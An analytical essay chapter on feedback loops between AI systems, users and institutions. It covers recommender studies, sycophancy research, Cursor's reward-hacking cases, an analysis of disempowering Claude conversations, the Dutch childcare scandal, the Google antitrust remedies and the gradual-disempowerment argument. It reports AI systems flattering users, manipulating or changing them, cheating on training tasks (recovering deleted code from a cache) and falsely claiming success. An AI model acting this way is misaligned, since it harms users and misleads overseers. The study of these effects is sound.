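Most of the models in these experiments exploited users without changing them. A system can also raise its score by changing who its users are or what they want. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as any change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour.

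Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning to predict better or by making its users more predictable, either by driving away people with unusual tastes or by narrowing everyone's interests. Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision warning also changes the data when it makes drivers brake, as it is meant to.

Training rewards the shift in users only if recommendations get credit for its consequences. If engineers train a recommender on each click separately, a recommendation gets no credit for making next week's users easier to predict. Changing users would still raise the score, but this method doesn't train the recommender to do it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden". The distinction resembles the earlier one between stable and optimal models, where only the optimal model accounts for its own effect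 on the data.

They tested this with a simple game in which a player either cooperates or defects each round. Cooperating loses the player half a point now and gains one point in the next round. Cooperation stands for the unwanted behaviour, giving up some accuracy now to get easier users later. A simple learner trained only on its immediate reward defected, as intended.

The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had recently cooperated were collecting the benefits, so they were more likely to be copied. Cooperation became common in large groups of learners, although the reward had not changed. Another standard algorithm sometimes went wrong even without an outer loop, and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so cooperation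 and high rewards often occurred together.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that seeing an article increases interest in similar ones and that satisfied users visit more often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop changed their users more than equally accurate recommenders without it. The researchers built some change into the simulation, so the relevant finding is the difference between the training methods.

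Their proposed remedy is to move each learner regularly between separate groups of users, so that any change one learner causes benefits another. This worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

A company's release process can also act as an outer loop. Suppose a company gives two versions of a chatbot to separate groups for two months and keeps the one with more returning users. If more users return to one version because it made them dependent on it, the company will have selected for dependence, even if training used only immediate reactions.

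This creates a dilemma for companies that want to avoid the short-term focus OpenAI blamed for its update. Han and colleagues suggest that future training use retention and trust as signals. These can reveal harm that a heart given within seconds would miss, but they also reward the model for changing its users over that time. Two turns of conversation were enough for this in Williams and colleagues' risky-advice setting, where the model influenced what the user did and then earned a higher rating for how the user felt afterwards. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm, though the researchers expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Whether real users' beliefs change in a lasting way is a separate question.

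### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempted hack alerts developers to a problem they can fix. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it assumes that the reward does capture what users want, which is in doubt.

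The argument is most convincing for coding. Programmers can run the code, see it fail and delete it, and Cursor can measure how much of it they keep. But both of Cursor's faults arose with real users already in the loop. A user who needed working code and got a broken tool call was presumably annoyed, but Cursor had discarded that example, so the annoyance didn't affect the reward. Staff caught the other fault by watching the rate of edits.

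Staff also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, Cursor's monitoring tools revealed that the model had recovered part of the deleted code's definition from a leftover cache file. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that engineers noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and that they sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Good monitoring seems to matter at least as much as whether the users are real or simulated.

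The argument is much weaker for personal advice, where users may like the fault. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI flattery, summarises a study by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models about 2,000 stories from an online forum whose readers had mostly judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. Participants also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again, so training on trust or repeat use would have rewarded the flattery.

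People can still recognise the value of disagreement if asked the right question. In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Lee (2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were more inclined to return, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. An ordinary chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the agreeable one. A company would therefore reward a different model if it asked users "Did you learn anything?" instead of "Did you like this?", though a model could presumably learn to game that question too.

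Real users are a useful check on faults that they can see, that soon cause them trouble, and that the company counts against the model. They offer little protection against a false claim that a booking succeeded, or against advice that feels good but does harm months later. An automatic check could compare the model's claim about the booking with the record of what the tool did. Bad advice leaves no such record, so a company would need judgements from people outside the conversation, like the forum readers in the *Science* study. It would have to keep some of those judgements out of the reward so that they remain an independent test.

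## Do people change in response to AI systems, and does that change return as data?

Outside judges are an independent check on a model only if AI systems haven't changed the judges too. Using AI may change what people believe, prefer or do, and it is a separate claim that their changed behaviour then enters the training data and alters later models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) combines the two claims into a "vicious loop", in which biased output shapes people's decisions, the results return to the training data, and each new model is more biased than the last. The paper offers this loop as an argument, and most experiments test only whether people change. People could change a great deal without affecting later models, for instance if developers trained only on older text.

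### Learning a bias from an AI partner

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

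Noise in the answers explains the jump. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards sadness, its bias was also 3 points, but when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. With no usable clue to the answer, the network gave the more likely one, as with the photos that a model labelled "nurse".

New participants then judged 300 groups of faces with a partner. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the partner's answer and could then change their own. The researchers measured bias in the first answers. They also varied where the partner's answers came from and what they told participants about the partner, with 50 people in each condition.

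| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | A person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

When people knew their partner was an AI, their share of "more sad" answers reached 61% in the last of six blocks. Believing that a partner was an AI made people much more willing to defer to it. But the human partners were also less biased than the AI, answering "more sad" about 55% of the time, so people had less bias to learn from them. The comparison doesn't show how people would respond to a human partner as biased and as consistent as the AI.

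The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went right. After 30 rounds with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points, their own estimates had shifted by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

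Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. Of the pictures it generated of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants viewed these pictures three at a time, for 1.5 seconds. They picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before viewing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the rate went from 28% to 27%. The researchers don't know how long such effects last.

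Despite the paper's title, the researchers never retrained a model on answers from the people it had changed. In one pass through the experiment, bias rose from 3 points in the first group to 11 points in the last block of a later group. The researchers would have needed to train another network on the later group's answers to learn whether a second pass would increase the bias further. There was also an opposing effect, since people working alone lost most of their initial bias with practice.

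### What a recommender can learn about its users

People's behaviour can return as misleading data about their tastes even if those tastes don't change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. Each user picked items partly by preference and partly by their position in the recommended list. The platform recorded only the choices, so it couldn't separate the effect of preference from the effect of position.

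The researchers measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped. If two people each watch ten videos and four are the same, they watch sixteen different videos between them, so the overlap is 4/16, or 25%. After a single round of training, overlap rose slightly above the level that ideal recommendations would produce, then fell back. When the platform retrained after every round, overlap kept growing with no matching gain for users. Users who benefited least from the recommendations generally became the most like their nearest neighbours. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence reduced overlap and served users better.

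A company may not notice the problem in its own tests. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites an experiment by Jadidinejad and colleagues in which new models trained or tested on one recommender's logs correlated strongly with that recommender. Choosing between new models using such logs therefore favours the model that most resembles the old recommender.

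*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulated two years of shopping with monthly retraining. As the simulated shoppers followed recommendations more often, each person's purchases became more evenly spread, but total sales became more concentrated with most, but not all, of the algorithms.

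These results are compatible. Suppose ten shoppers each buy ten units of a single product, no two buy the same product, and one of them buys vitamins. A recommender then leads the other nine to switch half their purchases to vitamins. Those nine baskets become more varied, but vitamins rise from 10% to 55% of all sales.

When simulated shoppers always followed the recommendations, the LightGCN algorithm raised the similarity between them by 110%, while NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm tested, lowered it by 33%. Retraining therefore doesn't always make people more alike, and a platform doesn't have to give up accuracy to prevent this. However, the simulated shoppers did not consider price or brand, and the researchers did not vary how often the platform retrained.

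### Experiments on real platforms

Field experiments support part of this account. Barlacchi and colleagues say their result matches one by Lee and Hosanagar (2018), who found that recommendations on a real shopping site broadened the range of products each person bought but narrowed the range sold overall. Other field studies that Barlacchi and colleagues reviewed found that recommendations steered people towards a narrower set of items or reduced the variety of what they listened to.

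The evidence on politics is just as mixed. The same review cites a large experiment in which Guess and colleagues (2023) found no short-term effect of filter bubbles on political attitudes. It also cites Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), who documented chains of recommendations leading to more extreme content. Both findings could be right, because seeing extreme material doesn't necessarily change someone's views.

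The null result is good evidence against a large, quick change in attitudes. It is weaker evidence against slow loops if the platform trains its next model on data from both groups of users, a problem that also limited the Los Angeles policing trial. Barlacchi and colleagues add that platform restrictions and short observation periods constrain such experiments.

### The lock-in hypothesis

With chatbots, the concern is that they may change people's beliefs as well as their choices. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back, people then become more confident in those beliefs, and later models learn from this increased confidence. Eventually a population may settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

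Their formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown number. In every round:

1. Each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement.
2. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs, giving weight λ₁ to each person's stated confidence.
3. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's belief, giving weight λ₂ to its stated confidence.

The person and the AI double count evidence. The person treats the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier belief, and the AI then treats the person's increased confidence as new evidence. Every two rounds, this recirculated confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth if this product is at most 1. If it exceeds 1, the group has no chance of doing so.

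With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. After twenty rounds, the confidence in circulation has grown about a millionfold, while each person has made only twenty new measurements. The random errors in the early measurements therefore outweigh everything people learn later.

How easily the condition for lock-in is met depends on how the AI combines people's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because, with 100 people, it only requires both weights to exceed 0.1. But if the AI averages beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own, however large the group. The danger is much greater if the AI treats a million people repeating its own answer as a million independent sources. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a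 larger group, and that lock-in could be prevented by fact-checking and by sources of AI ability that don't depend on people.

If double counting is the cause, discounting repeated information should help. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) used a simulated loop to test models trained to do this. Each round added an AI report and up to three human repetitions of it, but no new evidence. Average errors fell by 65–77% for one family of models and 79–91% for another. A real chatbot would first have to recognise which of its users' opinions originally came from a chatbot.

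Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, with 100 agents run by a small OpenAI model. The agents held opinions on topics such as population decline and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which summarised the agents' own opinions. The group ended up close to one extreme on all four topics. Real groups may converge less. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites preliminary experiments by Gaubert and colleagues in which mixed groups of people and AI ended up less polarised.

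### Evidence from a year of ChatGPT use

Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in among real users by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. They mainly measured how far apart two concepts from users' messages tended to be in the tree. They concentrated on morality, politics and religion.

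Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also examined the three dates when the website switched to a newer model version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend suggests the switch had an effect. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. All six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but the result was statistically significant for only two, and not for the main one (p = 0.07).

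Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. There are only three dates, and something else may have changed around the same time. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer human data. If it handled political questions differently, people might ask fewer of them, even if its developers had used no recent conversations in training. The drops are therefore better evidence that models affect people's messages than that changed people affect later models.

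A narrower range of topics is also different from a firmly held false belief. A company could run a stronger test by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learn from recent users, then assigning them to people at random.

### When people hand over their judgement

The smallest version of this loop involves one person and one chatbot, and can develop within a single conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if their beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop reflecting their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

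A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary. The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential.

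| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

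Mild cases were far more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Users usually asked for this kind of help. Some repeatedly sought confirmation that others were persecuting them, and built a more elaborate story on each reply. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it, with reactions such as "It wasn't me."

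The rates of severe cases are uncertain. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of human ratings in over 95% of test cases, but under that standard a "severe" rating agrees with a "moderate" one. If the classifier wrongly rated even one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases involving beliefs would be false alarms. Actual harm is probably more common than the conversations show, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

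The study also found that, among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Training later models on these ratings could therefore reward them for misleading people.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether this happens with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used 360 artificial conversations designed to lead Claude to take over a person's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one with the highest score. Selecting by score had little effect on how often answers were disempowering, whereas relying on raw ratings might make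 such answers more common.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The increase is only weak evidence for a feedback loop.

Professional reviewers may change too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that prolonged use of AI agents weakens the critical skills needed to supervise them, and that training can then reinforce the poorer supervision. They cite evidence that skills decline, but their claim about training remains a hypothesis.

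### Do writing and ideas become more alike?

AI could also reduce the variety of human writing, which is the main source of fresh data for language models. Qiu and colleagues cite several studies that found a loss of variety across groups, including one by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) on creative ideas. As with the shoppers, an individual can benefit while the group becomes less varied. If a chatbot gives a thousand writers the same good plot, each may write a better story, but the stories will be similar.

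People can also preserve variety. In an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues (2026), cited in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, groups revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and variety better. This suggests that people's contributions matter, but it doesn't show whether people would keep contributing in the same way after years of writing with AI.

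Using several different models might also help. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. In each round, the models generated new text, which was pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. The researchers measured how well each model predicted real Wikipedia text.

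A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data, but it then deteriorated quickly. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best. Sixteen models started badly because each had little data, but they improved over time. The researchers suggest that different models can correct one another's errors. A single model's collapse was worse when the model was larger. Using different models still helped when 10% of each round's data was real text.

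This experiment involved no human writers, and it measured accuracy on Wikipedia text, not the variety of ideas. Its models differed because each started with separate data, whereas commercial developers train on large, overlapping parts of the web. Hodel and West cite research showing that commercial models produce broadly similar output. A writer who switches between several chatbots may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of brands.

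## How do the incentives of companies and public bodies keep a loop running?

The institution that runs an AI system is usually the only one that can repair it, since it holds the records and controls retraining. If it also gains from a fault, it has little reason to look for it. Official investigations have documented two different examples, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Google's dominance of web search.

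### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks their claims later. A parliamentary committee found that from 2012 the authority regarded parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document incorrectly or paid too small a share of the costs themselves (NL Times, 2020). These parents lost the benefit without explanation and had to repay what they had already received. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the authority wrongly treated as deliberate frauds.

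From 2013, a risk model helped decide whom to check. It scored each application, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why a score was high. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator, and judged this discriminatory.

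The model had learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, so what they counted as wrongdoing mattered a great deal. To use invented numbers, suppose officials check 1,000 high-scoring applications and find mistakes in 300, of which 20 are deliberate fraud. If they record every mistake as fraud, the model appears to be right 30% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. A model trained on those records would learn to find people who struggle with forms, including many whose first language isn't Dutch. Its apparent success would also be a reason to keep using it.

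The Dutch tax authority faced both political and financial pressure to pursue benefit fraud. In 2013 the media revealed that gangs had used Bulgarian citizens to claim benefits, and parliament demanded tougher action. Amnesty International reports that the authority then had to show that its fraud campaign recovered enough money to cover its costs. The authority also reclaimed the whole benefit when parents could not account for part of it. If a family had received €10,000 and could not document €500 of its costs, the authority could demand the full €10,000 back. Treating small errors more harshly therefore made the campaign look more successful when measured by the money it demanded.

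A successful appeal could have broken the loop by reclassifying a recorded fraud as an honest mistake. But the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A second parliamentary inquiry into how the scandal happened blamed all three branches of the state in its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and law"). According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), the inquiry found that the cabinet and parliament had failed residents, the tax authority had acted unlawfully and the judiciary had offered no protection.

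The official findings support some links in this loop much better than others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Political pressure led to harsher enforcement | Documented by the 2024 inquiry |
| Nationality affected the risk score | Documented by the Data Protection Authority |
| Officials treated paperwork errors as fraud | Documented by the 2020 committee |
| Courts let harsh decisions stand | Documented by the 2024 inquiry |
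| The need to recover money changed individual decisions | Partly inferred: the pressure is documented, its effect on each case is not |
| Wrong fraud findings made later versions of the model more biased | Inferred |

The last link is the feedback loop in the strict sense. It is plausible because Amnesty International describes the model as self-learning, but confirming it would require comparing successive versions of the model. The harsh treatment also began a year before the model came into use. The model probably influenced which families suffered, while the law and the officials determined what happened to them. BTW Media, a trade publication, similarly warns against looking for a single technical cause.

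Correction took years. In March 2017, a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but managers did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group that August. The Council of State changed its position in 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December, but the fine was a weak incentive to change because one part of the state was paying another.

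Removing the fault did not undo the damage. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Fines rose from €30,000 to €170,000 when the couple fell behind, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, though that figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused. Of 722 families who had asked for help by early 2024, 23 had their children back home.

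### How search data kept Google ahead

Google's loop ran on success, which makes it harder to call a fault. Most people who use its search engine are presumably content with the results. In August 2024 a US federal court nevertheless ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and part of its reasoning describes a feedback loop:

1. Google pays browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default.
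2. Most people keep the default, so Google receives most queries.
3. Google records how people respond to the results and uses these records to improve its search engine.
4. Better results and more users bring in more advertising revenue, which pays for the next round of defaults.

The records in the third step include which link someone clicks, how long they hover over it and how quickly they return to the results, according to the court's opinion as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. The court calls such data the raw material that Google uses to improve its search services.

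In its 2024 ruling, the court found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that it had paid $26.3 billion for default positions in 2021 alone. The ninefold advantage matters mostly for rare queries. Suppose half the people who enter a certain query click the first result, and each search engine estimates that share from its own records. If Google receives the query 90,000 times and its rivals 10,000 times, their margins of error are 0.3 and 1 percentage points, a difference that hardly matters. If Google receives it 90 times and its rivals 10 times, the margins are 10 and 31 points. There are also a great many rare queries. In a sample of 3.7 million distinct queries on Google and Microsoft's Bing, 93% had appeared only on Google.

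The loop also weakened Google's reason to serve its users well. The court cited a 2020 internal study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This implies that unhappy users had too few attractive alternatives for their displeasure to reduce Google's income. It doesn't show that Google actually made its results worse.

### Opening the loop by court order

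In September 2025 the same court decided what Google must do about it. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) bans exclusive distribution contracts and orders Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and its data on how users interact with results. The court excluded advertising data and narrowed the other datasets to match the illegal conduct. Competitors can also buy Google's search results to show to their own users while they develop their own technology. The judgment lasts six years.

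The court left the first step of the loop largely in place, since Google may still pay to be the default, though no longer exclusively. The judge reasoned that ending the payments would substantially harm the companies that receive them, and that in some cases the harm would be "crippling". The companies' dependence on the loop's revenue thus became a reason not to cut it off. The states that joined the case have appealed, arguing that without a ban on payments Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

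Sharing the data has been slow. The contract limits took effect on 3 February 2026, but according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), competitors were expected to start receiving data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. A technical committee must first have all its members and procedures in place. Competitors then have to meet security standards, accept regular audits, present a plan to invest and compete in search, and pose no risk to national security. Once the plaintiffs have settled the privacy safeguards, Google has six months to implement them.

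Some of the delay came from small matters. In early April the committee asked to interview a Google employee who knew the company's security standards. A month later Google had not named one, although it answered a later request for documents within four days. In mid-August the two sides were still discussing who would cover the legal risks of the committee's staff, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026).

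Google asked the court to suspend the data-sharing order during its appeal. MLex (2026) reports that the judge refused in May 2026 because sharing was still months away, but required 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access so that Google can ask again. Both sides wanted the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government filed its case in October 2020, so even on the most hopeful schedule, Google will have kept learning from its users for six years before a rival receives any data.

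The European Union has moved faster through the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms in advance. In July 2026 it ordered Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with AI chatbots that can search the web, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*. Recipients will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google sought a filter that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries but did not get it, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*.

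Rivals most need the rare queries, but these are also the most likely to identify somebody, such as a search combining a surname with an illness. Google appealed in September, arguing that the order makes it share people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The objection has merit, although it also serves Google's commercial interest.

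Licences are due to start in January 2027. Rivals that take one must pass external audits, but Google reports its own costs, which determine the price, and its own figures on what its filters remove. The search company DuckDuckGo has asked who will check those numbers (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

### Does the advantage carry over to AI assistants?

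The American court wrote that the remedies proceedings were as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to generative AI as about competition in search. Assistants often look up current information before they answer, so a company with better search can offer a better assistant. Assistants also collect users' reactions, and Meta and Cursor have already trained their models on such reactions.

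Companies want this data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six leading American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic joined the other five only in August 2025, when it began asking users of its consumer products to allow training on their new conversations. The setting was on by default, and if users agreed, Anthropic would keep their conversations for five years instead of 30 days. OpenAI also trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Both companies exclude business customers' data by default.

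These defaults affect what a model learns as well as how much. If the training data excludes office workers' conversations but includes private ones, it will contain relatively more requests for personal advice, where people may reward flattery, and fewer work tasks where a mistake soon becomes obvious.

Companies are also starting to earn advertising revenue from people's use of AI. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI in most countries to choose the advertisements they see. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence the answers. Advertising gives a company another reason to prefer long and frequent conversations, whether or not they help the user.

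Still, data may well protect the leading assistants less than it protected Google. ChatGPT reached a mass audience with a model built mainly from public text and paid annotators' judgements, before OpenAI had many users to learn from. The court noted that by September 2025 tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they once got from search engines, while no new competitor had entered the search market. The list of Google's competitors in the August 2026 status report includes OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Perplexity and SpaceXAI, all founded long after Google came to dominate search.

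Search engines and language models also use data differently. A search engine benefits from records of the particular query, whereas a language model can answer a question nobody has asked before by combining what it learned from other text. Users' reactions to chatbots are sparse and hard to interpret, and Cursor gained only modestly from training on them.

The advantage of having user data is probably greatest for assistants that carry out tasks. A record of a programmer accepting, changing or deleting an AI system's work contains information that public text lacks, and the outcome of that work is easier to judge than the outcome of a conversation. SpaceXAI used Cursor's data for Grok 4.5, which suggests that the company considered such records valuable but doesn't show how much they improved the model. A developer could find out by training a second model without user data, but would have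 little reason to publish the result.

Users may also find it hard to leave an assistant that remembers them, even if its underlying model is no better than a rival's. The company would then keep its users without any advantage in training data, and a court could not fix this by making the company share search logs.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern about institutions to society as a whole. They argue that people could lose control over their future without any AI system seizing power, because companies, governments and cultural institutions would gradually stop needing them. The argument can be put as follows:

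1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push institutions to use the substitute, since those that hold back will lose ground to those that don't.
4. As institutions depend less on people, they will respond less to them, even if elections and consumer choice formally continue.
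5. Economic, political and cultural power reinforce one another, so people who have lost influence in one area will struggle to use another to win it back.
6. The loss could therefore become permanent, and in the worst case amount to an existential catastrophe.

A government that relies on income tax has to keep people employed and reasonably cooperative. If it collected nearly all its revenue from a few companies run largely by AI, it would have more reason to listen to those companies than to its citizens. Citizens could still vote, but the companies could pay for campaigns, and AI systems might write much of what voters read. Political scientists have long argued that, for a similar reason, governments funded by oil are less accountable, though they dispute how strong the effect is.

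No participant needs to want the outcome. A manager who replaces a department with AI agents is trying to cut costs, and a minister who automates benefit decisions wants shorter queues. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say the danger could emerge from existing trends and incentives, without a single transformative advance in AI. They think preventing it would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new basic research.

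### Objections and replies

The premise easiest to challenge is that institutions respond to people because they need them. Democracies spend large sums on pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, and many extended the vote to groups with little economic power. Laws and moral beliefs can outlast the bargaining power that helped create them. A defender of the premise can reply that pensioners used to work, that they vote in large numbers and that today's workers expect to grow old. There is no precedent for how a society treats its people when it needs almost none of them, but these examples suggest that the decline in responsiveness would be slower and less certain than the argument implies.

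Ownership also gives people influence. If they still own the companies, AI systems would work for them, and shareholders could live well without working. But most people own few shares, and property depends on courts and governments to protect it. If those institutions also stopped depending on citizens, ownership would offer less protection than it does now. This objection is therefore at least partly a proposal for governments to spread ownership more widely while people still have the power to demand it.

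AI could also strengthen people's influence. An assistant loyal to its user could read a contract, prepare an appeal or notice that a new law would harm the user. This would have helped the Dutch parents. But it doesn't remove the competitive pressure. Loyal assistants at many companies could each advise replacing staff, and each could be right about its own company's interests.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts such as those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption needs defending, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations and courts that enforce contracts. In Kasirzadeh's account, AI gradually erodes economic and political systems until they may collapse, which would presumably halt AI progress too. The problem is less serious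 for Kulveit and colleagues, because in their account institutions could keep working efficiently while no longer serving people. But they would still have to explain why people wouldn't notice and resist during the long period when institutions still needed human participation.

### What the two cases can tell us about it

The Dutch case supports the premise that institutions can fail together. Parents who got no help from the tax authority turned to the courts, which deferred to the authority, and for years parliament asked for more enforcement. But the state neglected these families because it was responding to voters and newspapers that wanted action against fraud, not because it had stopped depending on its citizens. The families belonged to a minority with little political power. People made the decisions at every stage, and the model only influenced which files they opened.

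Journalists, the ombudsman and members of parliament eventually forced a change, although the prime minister's party won the election two months after his government resigned. The ordinary means of correction arguably worked, but they took seven years, even in a country with a free press and with a system that officials could switch off.

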